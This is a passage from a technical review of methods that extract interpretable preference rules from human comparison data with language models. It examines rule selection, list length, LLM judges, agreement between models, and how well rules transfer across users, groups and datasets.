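Findeis and colleagues used a simpler method than greedy selection, ranking each rule separately by its correct votes minus its incorrect votes. Clifford and colleagues compared the two methods on the same candidate rules and got these average results for unrefined rules.

| Executor | Selection | Training (%) | Test (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
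| Majority vote | greedy | 70.5 | 61.5 | 9.0 |
| Majority vote | ranked singly | 66.8 | 62.7 | 4.1 |
| Priority vote | greedy | 66.8 | 60.7 | 6.1 |
| Priority vote | ranked singly | 66.1 | 61.4 | 4.7 |
| LLM judge | greedy | 66.9 | 64.5 | 2.4 |
| LLM judge | ranked singly | 66.7 | 64.1 | 2.6 |

The greedy rows should match the main results, and the paper says they do, but the two differ by up to 1.6 points. For example, the majority vote's training accuracy is 70.5% in the greedy rows and 69.5% in the main results. Comparing the two kinds of selection is therefore safer than comparing these results with the main ones.

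With majority voting, greedy selection scored 3.7 points higher than the other method in training but 1.2 points lower on the test. The intervals on the test scores are about two points either way, so the two methods may be equally accurate on new pairs.

The number of attempts helps to explain the difference. To choose 30 rules from 100, the greedy procedure tries 100 candidates for the first place, 99 for the second and so on down to 71 for the last. That makes 2,565 trial lists, and at each step the procedure keeps the one that happens to fit the training labels best. Ranking the rules individually needs only 100 scores.

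The scoring formula also favours broad rules, which is a drawback for a reader who wants precise ones but protects against rules that are right by chance. A rule that applies to only two pairs and is right on both earns two points, while one that applies to 260 pairs and is right on 60% of them earns 52.

Clifford and colleagues acknowledge that greedy selection may overfit slightly, but they prefer it because it produces more varied lists. When they ranked AlpacaEval rules singly, the top ten included three that are nearly the same, favouring responses that are more descriptive and elaborate, that give detailed justification, and that give more detailed actionable steps. The greedy list, drawn from the same candidates, includes rules about bullet points, code examples, character development, mood-setting elements, unnecessary spacing and more specific hashtags.

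Some of the greedy list's variety looks like overfitting. A rule about hashtags can matter only for the few prompts that call for them, and a procedure that selects rules to fix the remaining errors will pick up rules like this. Variety is still reasonable to want in a list that people will read, since near-duplicates waste space. A developer who wants variety with less overfitting could set a minimum coverage and then select greedily among the rules that pass, although Clifford and colleagues did not test that combination on unrefined rules.

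### How many rules to keep

Findeis and colleagues describe the maximum number of rules as a form of regularisation, meaning a limit on a model's flexibility that makes it fit the training data less closely so that it fits less noise.

The paper's own test of the limit on the number of rules used the invented dataset about cats, lemon ice cream and colours. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge, average agreement over six runs was 52.2% with one rule, 75.0% with three, 86.7% with five and 90.0% with ten. Agreement started low because one rule can't express three preferences, and the gain from five to ten is smaller than the variation between runs. The rules were scored on their own training pairs, so overfitting would also raise agreement. The experiment can therefore show when a list is too short, but it gives little evidence of when it is too long.

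On the real datasets of Clifford and colleagues, accuracy mostly levelled off beyond 20 to 30 rules, and shorter lists gave noisy results for some models. On Arena, accuracy fell once the list grew past that length. They explain the drop by saying that rules added later are worse and can outvote the better ones.

Adding rules with no predictive value makes a majority vote less accurate because every rule counts equally. For example, if five rules apply to every pair, each is right 65% of the time, and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right 76% of the time. If ten rules that vote at random are added, accuracy falls to 65%, no better than one of the original rules alone. Real rules apply to fewer pairs and tend to make the same mistakes, so the loss in practice is smaller but not zero.

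List length should affect other executors differently. A priority vote uses the added rules only when no higher-ranked rule applies, and a regression can shrink their weights towards zero. Findeis and colleagues point out that the best number of rules for an LLM judge also depends on how many the model can take into account at once. Clifford and colleagues drew their curve only for the majority vote, because testing the judge would have required a new round of LLM judgements for every list length. They then used 30 rules for the judge as well. The judge's 64.5% accuracy was therefore measured with a list whose length and contents were both suited to another executor.

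### Why a small decision tree cannot count votes

A decision tree can in principle represent any way of combining votes, including a majority vote, so it may seem odd that the learned trees did worse than a simple count. Clifford and colleagues explain this with a lemma. For an odd number $d$ of rules that all vote either A or B, any decision tree that always matches the majority needs at least

$$2^{(d-1)/2}$$

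leaves, where a leaf is an endpoint at which the tree makes a prediction.

For example, with five rules there are $2^5 = 32$ possible patterns of votes, and A has the majority in 16 of them. The path to a leaf that predicts A must include at least three votes for A, because otherwise the remaining votes could all go to B and give B the majority. That leaves at most two votes free, so the leaf covers at most $2^2 = 4$ patterns. The 16 patterns won by A therefore need at least 16/4 = 4 leaves.

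The number of leaves required is small for five rules but impractical for thirty. With 29 rules, the tree needs $2^{14}$, or 16,384, leaves for the A side alone. The trees had only 520 or 800 training pairs, so nearly all of those leaves would get no examples. Allowing "not applicable" votes doesn't lower the number, because the tree must still handle the patterns without them.

A priority vote, by contrast, can be written as a small tree. The tree checks the top rule, predicts at once if that rule picked a response, and otherwise moves on to the next. For $d$ rules this takes $2d+1$ leaves, or 61 for 30 rules. Keeping a tree small, whether for readability or to avoid fitting noise, therefore pushes it towards following a few leading rules rather than adding up many weak ones.

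The predictions are consistent with this account. On test pairs, the learned trees chose the same response as the priority vote 83.6% of the time and as the majority vote 74.7% of the time, although both figures have wide intervals. The lemma concerns only trees that match the majority on every possible pattern of votes, and a small tree could still agree with the majority on most of the patterns that actually occur. Clifford and colleagues therefore offer the lemma only as a possible explanation for the trees' poor scores.

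Boosted trees avoid the restriction because a sum of many small trees can approximate a count. Their test accuracy of 61.3% is about the same as the majority vote's 60.7%, so the extra flexibility did not yield a better way to combine the votes. It did lead them to fit more noise. With DeepSeek's rules on PRISM, the boosted trees reached 80.4% in training, six points above the majority vote, but scored 64.5% on the test, slightly below the majority vote's 65.2%.

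### Why the judge's small gap is weak evidence

The LLM judge lost only 1.9 points between training and test and had the best test accuracy. The design of the experiment supports a weaker conclusion than that the rules generalise well as long as a capable model applies them.

The selection procedure optimised the list of rules for the majority vote, and the judge is not given the votes. A rule selected because it happened to fix two training pairs directly raises the majority vote's training score, but to the judge it is one sentence among thirty, which it can ignore. With DeepSeek's rules on AlpacaEval, the majority vote's accuracy fell 8.3 points from training to test, while the judge's rose from 67.3% to 68.0%, even though most of the rules applied to no test pair.

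If so few of the rules applied, the judge must have decided most pairs some other way, probably by its own preferences. A judge that ignored the rules would have an expected gap of zero between training and test accuracy, because its decisions would not depend on the training labels. If a judge decided four pairs in five by its own preferences and the fifth by rules with a gap of 8.8 points, its overall gap would be about 1.8 points.

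The prompt that Clifford and colleagues used lists the rules and asks the judge which response is better overall based on them. It gives no guidance for pairs that no rule covers, so the judge is free to rely on its own preferences. Clifford and colleagues attribute part of the accuracy to these background preferences.

The results in *PReMISE* point in the same direction. They cover five earlier methods of producing a rule set, four of which extract rules from preference data. Judges given these rule sets averaged between 67.5% and 68.7% accuracy on held-out pairs, even though Inverse Constitutional AI supplied about three rules per dataset and *AutoRule* about 26. Auto-Rubric, which writes 20 criteria, had the highest average, although its typical criterion applied to only 3% of prompts on UltraFeedback. At that rate, fewer than one of the 20 criteria applies to the average prompt.

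Accuracy varied much more across methods when *PReMISE* predicted the choices without a judge, using a logistic regression on the rule scores. Cross-validated accuracy then ranged from 61.4% for Inverse Constitutional AI to 69.5% for CritiQ, a spread of about eight points. The two sets of averages are not strictly comparable, because the regressions used one model's scores while the judges' figure combines three, and the averaging over datasets also differs. The difference in spread is still large, and the simplest explanation is that much of the judges' accuracy came from the judges themselves rather than the rules. The smallest of the three judges, Qwen3-32B, was less accurate with the rules that *PReMISE* had filtered for agreement with the labels than with no rules.

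LLM judges may still use their rules, since GPT-4o's answers on reversed labels showed that a list can change its choices on a large share of pairs. But the size of the gap can't show how much a list contributes. This hardly matters to a developer who only wants labels for more pairs, and an LLM judge is the sensible choice for that task. The majority vote's 60.7% is the better figure for reporting what the annotators cared about, because it depends more directly on the content of the rules.

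Part of the 1.9-point gap may also come from harder test pairs rather than overfitting. The test sets have 128 or 400 pairs, and six models judging the same pairs will all score lower if those pairs are harder. Running the default judge would have settled the question, but Clifford and colleagues did not do so. Its accuracy on both the training and test pairs depends only on how difficult the pairs are for it. If it had also dropped by two points, the gap would reflect the draw of test pairs, and the rules would have barely overfitted. Its test score would also have shown how much of the 64.5% the rules added.

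Shuffled labels provide a second control. The researcher assigns the training labels at random, runs the whole pipeline, and scores the result against the shuffled training labels and the real test labels. If the majority vote scores above 50% in training, the excess is due to luck in selecting rules, and it shows how large that effect is for that pool of candidates and selection procedure. If the LLM judge still scores in the sixties on the real test labels with rules that explain nothing, the extracted rules contribute little to its accuracy. The control is inexpensive, as Clifford and colleagues estimate that all the results in their paper cost about $250 in model calls, which is roughly $7 per run of the pipeline.

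## Applying the same rules with a different model

A rule set is plain text, so a developer can extract it with one language model and use it with another. Developers often do this because companies retire old models and teams use cheaper ones for bulk labelling. Switching models also tests whether the rules contain what the first model learned from people's choices. If they do, the second model should apply them in much the same way and predict about as well. If accuracy drops, the first model was using some information that the rules leave out.

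### Fixing the rules and swapping the model

The test keeps the rule text and the test pairs the same and changes one model at a time. When researchers swap the voting model, they can compare votes rule by rule. Let $v_i$ and $w_i$ be two models' votes for one rule on pair $i$. The first measure is how often the models agree on whether the rule applies, and the second is how often they favour the same response when both think it does:

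$$\text{coverage agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\mathbf{1}\big[(v_i = \text{N/A}) \Leftrightarrow (w_i = \text{N/A})\big]$$

$$\text{vote agreement} = \frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[v_i = w_i \neq \text{N/A}]}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[v_i \neq \text{N/A and } w_i \neq \text{N/A}]}$$

Neither measure uses people's labels, so two models can agree perfectly when applying a rule that doesn't predict human judgements. Both measures need a baseline, because a model often gives different answers when it does the same task twice. Researchers therefore run one model twice and attribute only the disagreement beyond that baseline to the change of model.

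Changing the LLM judge requires a different baseline, because each judge has its own accuracy without the rules. The fair comparison is how much the rules add to each judge's accuracy.

### How two models read one rule

Clifford and colleagues sampled ten unrefined rules from each of their six models, 60 in all. Every model then voted on all 60 rules using test pairs from AlpacaEval, Arena and PRISM.

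| Who votes | Agree on whether the rule applies | Agree on which response it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Two different models | 82.8% | 72.2% |
| One model, run twice | 87.0% | 80.5% |

Chance inflates the figures for how often the models agree on whether a rule applies. Most extracted rules apply to few pairs, so two models that usually answer "not applicable" will usually agree. In the main experiments, the selected rules applied to about a sixth of the test pairs on average. Two models that each picked a random sixth of the pairs would agree on 72% of them. Chance agreement is higher than that here because some rules apply to nearly every pair and others to almost none.

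Agreement on the favoured response would be about 50% by chance. Agreement between two different models is 22 points above that, and agreement between two runs of one model is 30 points above it, so changing the model removes about a quarter of the agreement beyond chance. Clifford and colleagues conclude that a substantial part of the disagreement between models reflects different readings of the text. The results support a modest version of that claim, since different models disagree on 27.8% of votes but a single model disagrees with itself on 19.5%. Most of the disagreement would probably occur without any change of model.

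That 19.5% is surprisingly high. Clifford and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which makes a model always output its most probable next word, so repeated runs should be almost identical. If a model repeated its clear votes exactly and tossed a coin for the rest, it would have to toss a coin for 39% of its votes to produce that figure. The voting prompt may be partly responsible, because it discourages "not applicable" and tells an uncertain model to choose whichever response fits better overall. The model can then have to vote on a rule about mood-setting language even when both answers contain hardly any.

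GPT-5.4 nano, the weakest model, also lowers the average. The five pairings that include it agree on 66% of votes on average, compared with 75% for the other ten. DeepSeek v3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o agree with one another on 78% to 80%, about as often as the average model agrees with itself. Those three may be more consistent than average, though, and the intervals for individual pairings are mostly seven points or more either way.

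Rewriting the rules barely helped. With the refined ICAI+ rules, vote agreement between models was 73.0%, and agreement on whether a rule applies fell to 80.9%. Clifford and colleagues suggest that the refined rules are less ambiguous but more complex, and they attribute most of the fall to GPT-5.4 nano. (The paper's introduction gives 73.0% for the unrefined rules, but its detailed results give 72.2%.)

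Some rules are worded so vaguely that different models often apply them differently. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) had five models apply 56 rules from a written constitution for AI. For a rule about showing "a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one model disagreed with the others in more than 85% of the scenarios tested. Five models answering yes or no by coin toss would disagree 94% of the time. Rules extracted from preference data can be just as vague, such as one from AlpacaEval that favours the response with "a conclusive and meaningful resolution".

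### One model applying the rules in two ways

Predictions can change with how the rules are applied, even when the rules and the model stay the same. In the experiments of Clifford and colleagues, an LLM judge that read the 30 unrefined rules agreed with a majority vote over the same model's votes on 73.4% of test pairs (±4.2). The judge agreed with the priority vote on 71.0% and with the decision tree on 67.3%. The majority and priority votes agreed with each other on 83.4%, which suggests that reading the list as a whole changes more predictions than switching between these two ways of combining the votes.

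These agreement rates, together with the accuracies of the judge (64.5%) and the majority vote (60.7%), show where each was right:

| | Share of test pairs |
|---|---|
| Both right | 49.3% |
| Both wrong | 24.1% |
| Only the judge right | 15.2% |
| Only the majority vote right | 11.4% |

When the two disagree, the judge is right 57% of the time, so neither is reliable on those pairs. When they agree, they are right 67% of the time. Keeping only the labels on which both agree would discard more than a quarter of the data and improve accuracy by less than three percentage points over using the judge alone.

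### Giving one model's rules to another judge

Findeis and colleagues ran an early transfer test on AlpacaEval pairs with reversed labels. They gave the GPT-4o rule set that did best on the training pairs to two of Anthropic's Claude 3 models. Each judge labelled the same 65 test pairs four times. The GPT-3.5 Turbo figures come from their main experiment, which averaged over six rule sets written by GPT-4o.

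| Judge | Default judge (%) | With GPT-4o's rules (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 | 70.0 | 44 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24.2 | 58.9 | 35 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 36.9 | 59.7 | 23 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.9 | 39.5 | 4 |

The rules substantially changed the judgements of both Claude models, though they worked somewhat less well than with GPT-4o, and they hardly affected GPT-3.5 Turbo. The size of the loss is uncertain because GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus differ by about seven pairs, and repeating the test with one rule set on the same pairs doesn't show how other rule sets would perform. The Haiku score may also be too high, because the model probably gave no usable answer on eight of the 65 pairs. The score doesn't match a whole number of pairs out of 65, but it equals 34 out of 57.

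Reversed labels are also an easy test of transfer, since a judge can score well just by picking the worse answer. Rules about subtler preferences might transfer less well.

*Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that extracted rules transfer. Sun and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, propose a bank of about 1,000 rules that distinguish the chosen response from the rejected one in HelpSteer3. For each new prompt, a small network selects six rules, and a fitted weight determines how much each one counts. Sun and colleagues then froze the system, changed only the judge, and tested it on RubricBench, a set of 1,147 pairs that its designers filtered so that superficial cues would mislead a judge.

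| Judge | No rules (%) | With the frozen rules (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, which proposed the rules | 55.2 | 82.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 55.3 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 56.1 | 80.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 56.5 | 80.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 63.7 | 82.4 |

The four new judges, including those from other developers, kept most of the gain. However, the frozen system included weights as well as the text of the rules. When Sun and colleagues kept the same six rules per prompt but weighted them equally, the accuracy of GPT-OSS-120B fell to 64.3%. The weights therefore account for about two thirds of its 27.6-point gain, and a reader could not work them out from the rules. The judge also compares the two responses on one rule at a time, which leaves it less freedom than a judge that reads the whole list and gives one verdict.

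Rules may transfer more easily between related models. *EvoLM* (2026) trained a model to write rules using a small judge, Qwen3-1.7B, then tested its rules with other judges. On the RewardBench 2 benchmark, these rules beat those from an ordinary prompt by 22.7 points with Qwen3-8B, a larger model from the same family, but by only 3.4 points with OLMo-3-7B, a model from a different developer.

Whether rules transfer also depends on the new judge's ability. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that rules tuned for one of two strong judges, GPT-5.6 and Muse Spark 1.1, also worked with the other when the task was to tell expert human writing from a model's. A weak judge could not tell the two kinds of writing apart even with the rules. Together with the results for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-5.4 nano, this suggests that when rules fail to transfer, the cause is often the new judge's limits more than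 any flaw in the rules.

Researchers can also keep the same judge and change the model that writes the rules. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) tested this on human preferences between images, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge. The judge agreed with people 75.9% of the time without rules, 77.5% with rules from the small model Qwen3-VL-8B, 78.3% with rules from GPT-5 and 79.2% with its own rules. The paper reports that the small model's rules produced more than half of the gain from the judge's own rules, but they raised agreement by 1.6 points compared with 3.3, which is slightly less than half.

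### Judges from late 2026

Clifford and colleagues measured agreement among the same six models they tested for accuracy, the newest being GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano. Stronger models were available by late 2026, but there seems to be no published test of how well they agree when applying extracted rules. The closest evidence uses scoring criteria supplied with benchmarks instead of extracted rules.

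*ComplexIF* (2026), a benchmark for following complicated instructions, had three judges score identical responses from 14 models. The average pass rate was 68.1% with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, 64.3% with GPT-OSS 120B and 61.2% with GPT-5.5. The judges' leniency also varied with the model being scored, which, unlike uniform leniency, could change which of two responses a judge prefers. Claude Opus 4.6's responses passed 6.0 percentage points more often than Gemini 3.1 Pro's when Claude Opus 4.6 was itself the judge, and 1.6 points more often when GPT-5.5 was.

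A developer might respond by rewriting rules until the models agree about them. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested this with five judges, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. Without using any human labels, they had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite the criteria on which the judges disagreed most. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. On a set of news summaries, the rewriting raised alpha by 0.069 from a starting value of 0.577. Rewriting the same number of other criteria, chosen at random, produced almost none of this gain.

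Agreement with the human experts, measured by rank correlation, did not improve (change of −0.007, 95% interval −0.037 to 0.021). Models can therefore converge on one interpretation of a rule without that interpretation being closer to what people meant. On the two other benchmarks, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the criteria Han and Kim had set in advance.

*PReMISE* found a similar split. Three judges agreed with each other more when they used the rules from Inverse Constitutional AI (alpha 0.558) than with Auto-Rubric's (0.319), but Auto-Rubric's rules were slightly more accurate on held-out pairs. The ranking of methods also depended on the judge. When judges read the list of rules and gave a direct verdict, Inverse Constitutional AI's rules ranked first of seven sets with Qwen3-32B and fifth with DeepSeek-V3. A claim that one extraction method beats another by a point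 or two therefore needs evidence from more than one judge.

### Different rule sets with the same score

Using a different model to extract the rules can produce a completely different list that predicts equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. It occurs throughout machine learning, and Findeis and colleagues list it among the main limitations of their method.

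The two PRISM rule sets that scored 65.7% and 66.0% came from DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o mini. DeepSeek's first ten rules include one favouring the response that fully embodies a character's traits, while GPT-4o mini's include one about not mentioning previous recipe failures. Clifford and colleagues picked these runs because their test scores were so close. The example shows that different rule sets can score almost the same, but not how often this happens.

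Those scores also came from LLM judges, each using the same model that had extracted the rules. With a majority vote, DeepSeek's set scored 65.2% and GPT-4o mini's 60.8%. On 400 test pairs the difference could be chance, but the judges' own preferences may also have brought two unequal rule sets to the same level. Testing each rule set with both judges, and both judges without rules, would help separate these explanations.

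Sun and colleagues provide a cleaner example because they kept the judge the same. On RubricBench, GPT-OSS-120B scored 82.8% with the extracted rules and 83.1% with rules that people had written for each prompt, but it chose different responses on 26.8% of the pairs. Of those pairs, it was right on 152 with the extracted rules and on 155 with the human-written rules.

Overall accuracy is a poor way to tell such competing rules apart because the qualities people like tend to occur together. A longer answer, for instance, often has more examples and headings. If two rules give the same verdict on 90% of pairs and their true accuracies differ by two points, it takes about 960 test pairs just to reduce the margin of error on that difference to two points. Searching unlabelled data for pairs on which the rules disagree and asking people to judge those is more efficient, because each judgement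 contradicts one of the rules.

### Reading the rules as reasons

Several lists of rules can fit the same choices, so a good score is not evidence that people had the listed reasons in mind. Findeis and colleagues state that they claim no causal link between a rule and an annotator's reasoning, and their software displays a warning whenever it generates a rule set. They are most concerned about explanations of demographic groups' choices, because someone could pick whichever well-fitting list supports a prejudice.

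They reply that a rule which merely correlates with the labels can still reveal a bias. If a harmful rule reproduces many of the annotators' choices, the data can be read as rewarding that rule, whatever the annotators intended, and a reward model trained on the data may learn to reward it too. The rule doesn't have to be the only good explanation of the choices to reveal such a bias.

The reply is sound as long as the correlation is real and doesn't depend on how one model interprets the rule. Findeis and colleagues give the example of a preference for redundant or verbose answers in some AlpacaEval rule sets, but the evidence for redundancy is weak, since a nearly identical rule did no better than chance on the full dataset. Their finding that PRISM's annotators favoured overly lengthy responses is stronger because it rests on thousands of pairs. GPT-4o mini cast all of those votes, but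 a word count could check the result without a language model. A rule about vagueness or neutrality can't be checked that way, so a second voting model should confirm the correlation before anyone changes the data because of it.

Findeis and colleagues warn that the data may contain harmful biases even if the list has no harmful rules, because the method is unlikely to find them all. Clifford and colleagues propose looking for pairs whose predicted label changes with the voting model or the executor. For those pairs, the rules are too vague or don't settle a conflict, and people can review the pairs before a developer trains on the data.

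## Testing on other annotators, prompts and datasets

A rule that two models read the same way may still fail on choices from another source. Findeis and colleagues used a single model to apply a rule favouring responses that put neutrality before information. The rule picked the preferred response 58.0% of the time on PRISM and 40.8% of the time on Arena. The two datasets had different people, questions and responses, and any of these differences could have reversed the result. Most published tests on new people, prompts or datasets change several of these at once, so they give clearer evidence that rules fail to transfer than of why they fail.

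### Two users and each other's rules

Findeis and colleagues picked two Arena users whose preferences seemed to differ, user A with 12 choices and user B with nine, and extracted three rules for each. GPT-4o then used each user's rules to predict both users' choices. The table gives the average accuracy over six runs.

| Rules given to the judge | User A's 12 choices | User B's 9 choices |
|---|---|---|
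| User A's | 93.1% | 79.6% |
| User B's | 83.3% | 94.4% |
| None (default judge) | 83.3% | 88.9% |

Each user's own rules predicted that user's choices best. User B's rules matched the default judge on user A's choices, and user A's rules did worse than the default judge on user B's. These are small numbers of choices, though. On user A's 12 choices, user A's rules got an average of 1.2 more right than user B's, and on user B's nine choices, user B's rules got an average of 1.3 more right than user A's.

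Neither user had a test split, so each user's own rules would have an advantage over the other user's even if the two had identical tastes.

A shuffling test could measure this advantage. The researcher would pool the 21 choices, split them at random into sets of 12 and nine, extract rules from each set and apply them to both. The random sets don't differ systematically in taste, so any advantage for a set's own rules comes from overfitting. The real users' advantage is evidence of different tastes only if it is larger than the advantage in the random sets. Each shuffle takes two runs at about $1.10 each, so 20 shuffles would cost around $44.

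The users also asked about different things. User A's rule sets refer to the wordplay in a joke and the historical timeline of The Beatles, while user B's call for definitive endings to stories and a consistently dark tone. These preferences are compatible, but most of user A's rules are irrelevant to user B's conversations.

In such cases the judge was told to choose at random and ignore its own opinion, which should have pushed accuracy towards 50%. But when it used user B's rules to predict user A's choices, it was as accurate as the default judge, so it may have kept using its own preferences. The experiment shows that a rule set can be specific to one user's choices, but it provides no evidence about whether the rules would predict that user's next choice.

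### Two regional groups

PRISM's creators reported that people born in one region ranked the model Mistral-7b unusually high and that people born in another ranked Llama-2-7b unusually low. To look for an explanation, Findeis and colleagues extracted rules from 30 pairs that Mistral won with the first group (A) and 80 pairs that Llama lost with the second (B). These tests also had no split between training and test data.

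| Rules given to the judge | Group A's 30 pairs | Group B's 80 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Group A's | 77.2% | 37.9% |
| Group B's | 50.0% | 61.5% |
| None (default judge) | 58.3% | 57.1% |

The scores of each group's own rules have the same flaw as the users' scores. The other two combinations are held-out tests, because neither group's rules came from the other group's pairs. The more informative of these two scores is 37.9%, which is 12 points below guessing. The margin of error for guessing on 80 pairs is 11 points, so group A's rules probably favour the response that group B rejected. Reversing every answer would have given a score of 62.1%, as good as that of the rules extracted from group B's own pairs.

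Nearly all of group A's published rule sets favour concise answers without repetition or irrelevant material, while group B's often favour more detail. Across all of PRISM, a rule favouring the more concise and structured response applied to 94.6% of pairs and was right on only 42.7% of those. Group B's result is within the margin of error of that figure, so group B seems to prefer fuller answers about as much as PRISM's annotators do in general, and group A seems to be the exception.

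It's less clear whether the exception comes from the annotators or the pairs, because Mistral won every pair in group A. A useful control would extract rules from pairs where annotators from everywhere else preferred Mistral. If those rules also favour concision, they describe how Mistral writes, and group A's preference for the model still needs an explanation.

Group B's rule sets also show signs of overfitting. The best set has a rule favouring responses that suggest discussing a problem with an employer, and the median set has one favouring responses that stress freshness and deliciousness. Each rule probably comes from a handful of conversations, and neither is likely to distinguish one region's tastes from another's.

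### How much people differ within one dataset

A larger collection with many choices per person allows a better measurement. Community Alignment identifies its annotators, and Movva and colleagues used this to estimate how much the effect of each feature varies from person to person. For feature $j$ and annotator $a$, they fitted

$$\Pr(y=1)=\sigma(\alpha+\beta_{j,a}\,z_j+\gamma\,\ell_\Delta),\qquad \beta_{j,a}\sim N(\beta_j,\tau_j^2)$$

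The symbols are the same as in their earlier regression, except that each annotator now has a separate coefficient $\beta_{j,a}$. The average coefficient is $\beta_j$, and $\tau_j$ is the spread of the coefficients around it. They fitted a regression for each annotator, then combined the results, allowing for the uncertainty in each one.

If the coefficients follow a normal distribution, the share of people whose preference is opposite to the average is $\Phi(-|\beta_j|/\tau_j)$. The last column of the table gives this share, calculated from the published estimates.

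| Feature | Average effect $\beta_j$ | Spread $\tau_j$ | People with the opposite preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| uses prose instead of a list | −0.37 | 0.42 | 19% |
| offers cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details | −0.26 | 0.21 | 11% |
| stresses sustainable, eco-friendly options | −0.28 | 0.22 | 10% |
| answers directly with practical suggestions | 0.39 | 0.22 | 4% |

Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of people in this dataset prefer responses without lists. A rule favouring lists would therefore do well on the dataset as a whole but predict the wrong preference for these people. Testing on new pairs from the same people can't reveal this, because the minority's choices make up the same share of the training and test sets. Accuracy has to be calculated separately for each person.

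Movva and colleagues also checked whether the spread is similar among new people. They split the annotators who had made at least 200 choices into two halves and estimated $\tau_j$ for 31 features in each. The two sets of estimates had a rank correlation of 0.77, so a feature that divides one half usually divides the other too. This is the closest the literature on extracted rules comes to a test on unseen people, but it doesn't measure how accurately a rule set predicts a new person's choices.

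Preferences also differ between demographic groups. For each feature, Movva and colleagues compared a regression that had one coefficient for everybody with one that had a separate coefficient for each group. The preference for lists over prose varied with age, education and gender. The reaction to sustainability varied with country and politics, and the reaction to cultural or spiritual reflections varied most strongly with politics. They reported significance levels but not the sizes of the differences, and in a dataset this large even a small difference can be highly significant. Group membership may therefore predict a person's choices much less well than a few of that person's own choices would, which is the idea behind fitting weights for each person.

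### Rules for one goal applied to another

The strongest test of transfer between purposes uses the two halves of HH-RLHF. In the helpfulness half, people made ordinary requests and chose the more helpful answer. In the harmlessness half, they tried to provoke harmful answers and chose the less harmful one. In each of three runs, Findeis and colleagues extracted rules from 100 pairs in each half and tested both sets of rules on 1,000 new pairs from each half.

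The rule sets that beat the default judge on their own half did not transfer well to the other half, in either direction. Unlike in the tests on users and groups, neither rule set was extracted from any of the test pairs, so memorised details can't explain the difference. The result also fits the content of the rules, since every harmlessness rule set included a rule against promoting illegal actions, while the helpfulness rule sets often rewarded a helpful tone and engagement with the user.

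Findeis and colleagues attribute the failure to a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, which Anthropic had already reported when it published the data. When someone asks for help with a crime, the most harmless answer is a refusal, which gives no help. In such a conversation, a rule about engaging with the user favours the wrong response.

The harmlessness rules may fail on ordinary requests because they rarely apply, whereas the helpfulness rules may fail on harmful requests because they favor the wrong response. For example, a rule against promoting illegal actions does little to decide between two responses to a recipe request, because neither promotes anything illegal. Accuracy can help separate the two cases, since a majority vote over rules that don't apply should score about 50%, while rules that reward the opposite quality should score clearly below it. An LLM judge is less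 useful for this diagnosis, since its own preferences can determine its choice when the rules don't apply.

The two halves share a source, a company and a format, so a developer could easily treat them as one dataset. A single rule set extracted from both would need conditions that depend on the request, or it would reflect whichever half supplied more pairs.

### One rule on three datasets

Findeis and colleagues also tested their hand-picked rules, which came from 500 PRISM pairs and 500 Arena pairs, on 648 pairs from AlpacaEval, 5,115 from Arena and 7,490 from PRISM. Each cell gives the rule's accuracy, with its coverage in brackets.

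| The rule favours a response that | AlpacaEval | Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| provides a numbered list | 73.4% (12.2%) | 62.3% (45.5%) | 71.6% (17.7%) |
| puts neutrality before information | 50.0% (2.2%) | 40.8% (10.2%) | 58.0% (46.2%) |
| takes a firm, unqualified position | 58.6% (10.8%) | 57.1% (11.4%) | 49.1% (31.2%) |
| is too vague and general | 30.4% (15.7%) | 26.8% (9.6%) | 26.1% (23.1%) |
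| has a friendlier, more casual tone | 43.8% (67.3%) | 43.3% (61.2%) | 41.1% (74.5%) |

The dislike of vague answers carries over best from one dataset to another. People rejected the vaguer response about 70% to 74% of the time in all three datasets, so a rule that chooses the less vague response would be a good candidate for general use.

The numbered-list rule predicts the same direction of preference on every dataset, but its accuracy is 9 points lower on Arena than on PRISM, well outside the margin of error of about 3 points. Its strength, which combines coverage and accuracy, is still highest on Arena, at 0.11 compared with 0.08 on PRISM and 0.06 on AlpacaEval. This is because the rule applies to many more pairs on Arena.

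The neutrality rule was right on most of the PRISM pairs it applied to but wrong on most of the Arena pairs. It applied to about 3,460 pairs on PRISM and 520 on Arena, and the 17-point difference in accuracy has a margin of error of only 4.5 points, so the reversal is real. On AlpacaEval it applied to about 14 pairs, too few for its 50.0% accuracy to count as evidence. Pooling the datasets could easily hide the reversal. If the same rates held in the 1,000 pairs that produced the candidate rules, the rule would have applied to about 280 of them and been right on 55%. It would have passed the 10% coverage threshold and looked mildly useful.

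The rule's wording may also combine two preferences. Movva and colleagues found that PRISM's annotators favoured a neutral, formal tone (a 9-point higher win rate) and disliked responses that declined to give an opinion on a controversial topic (14 points lower). A rule about neutrality "over providing information" covers both, so its 58.0% is probably an average of cases where people welcomed a balanced answer and cases where they disliked an evasive one.

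Two studies can disagree even about what users of the same site prefer. The rule favouring casual, friendly responses was right on only 43.3% of Arena pairs, whereas Movva and colleagues found that Arena's users strongly prefer an informal, expressive tone. Length is one likely reason, because casual answers tend to be short, Arena's users tend to prefer long ones, and only Movva and colleagues held length constant. They also used later releases of Arena's data, a different voting model and a description that mentions jokes and emojis. A researcher should check that both measurements treat length the same way before concluding that a rule has failed to transfer.

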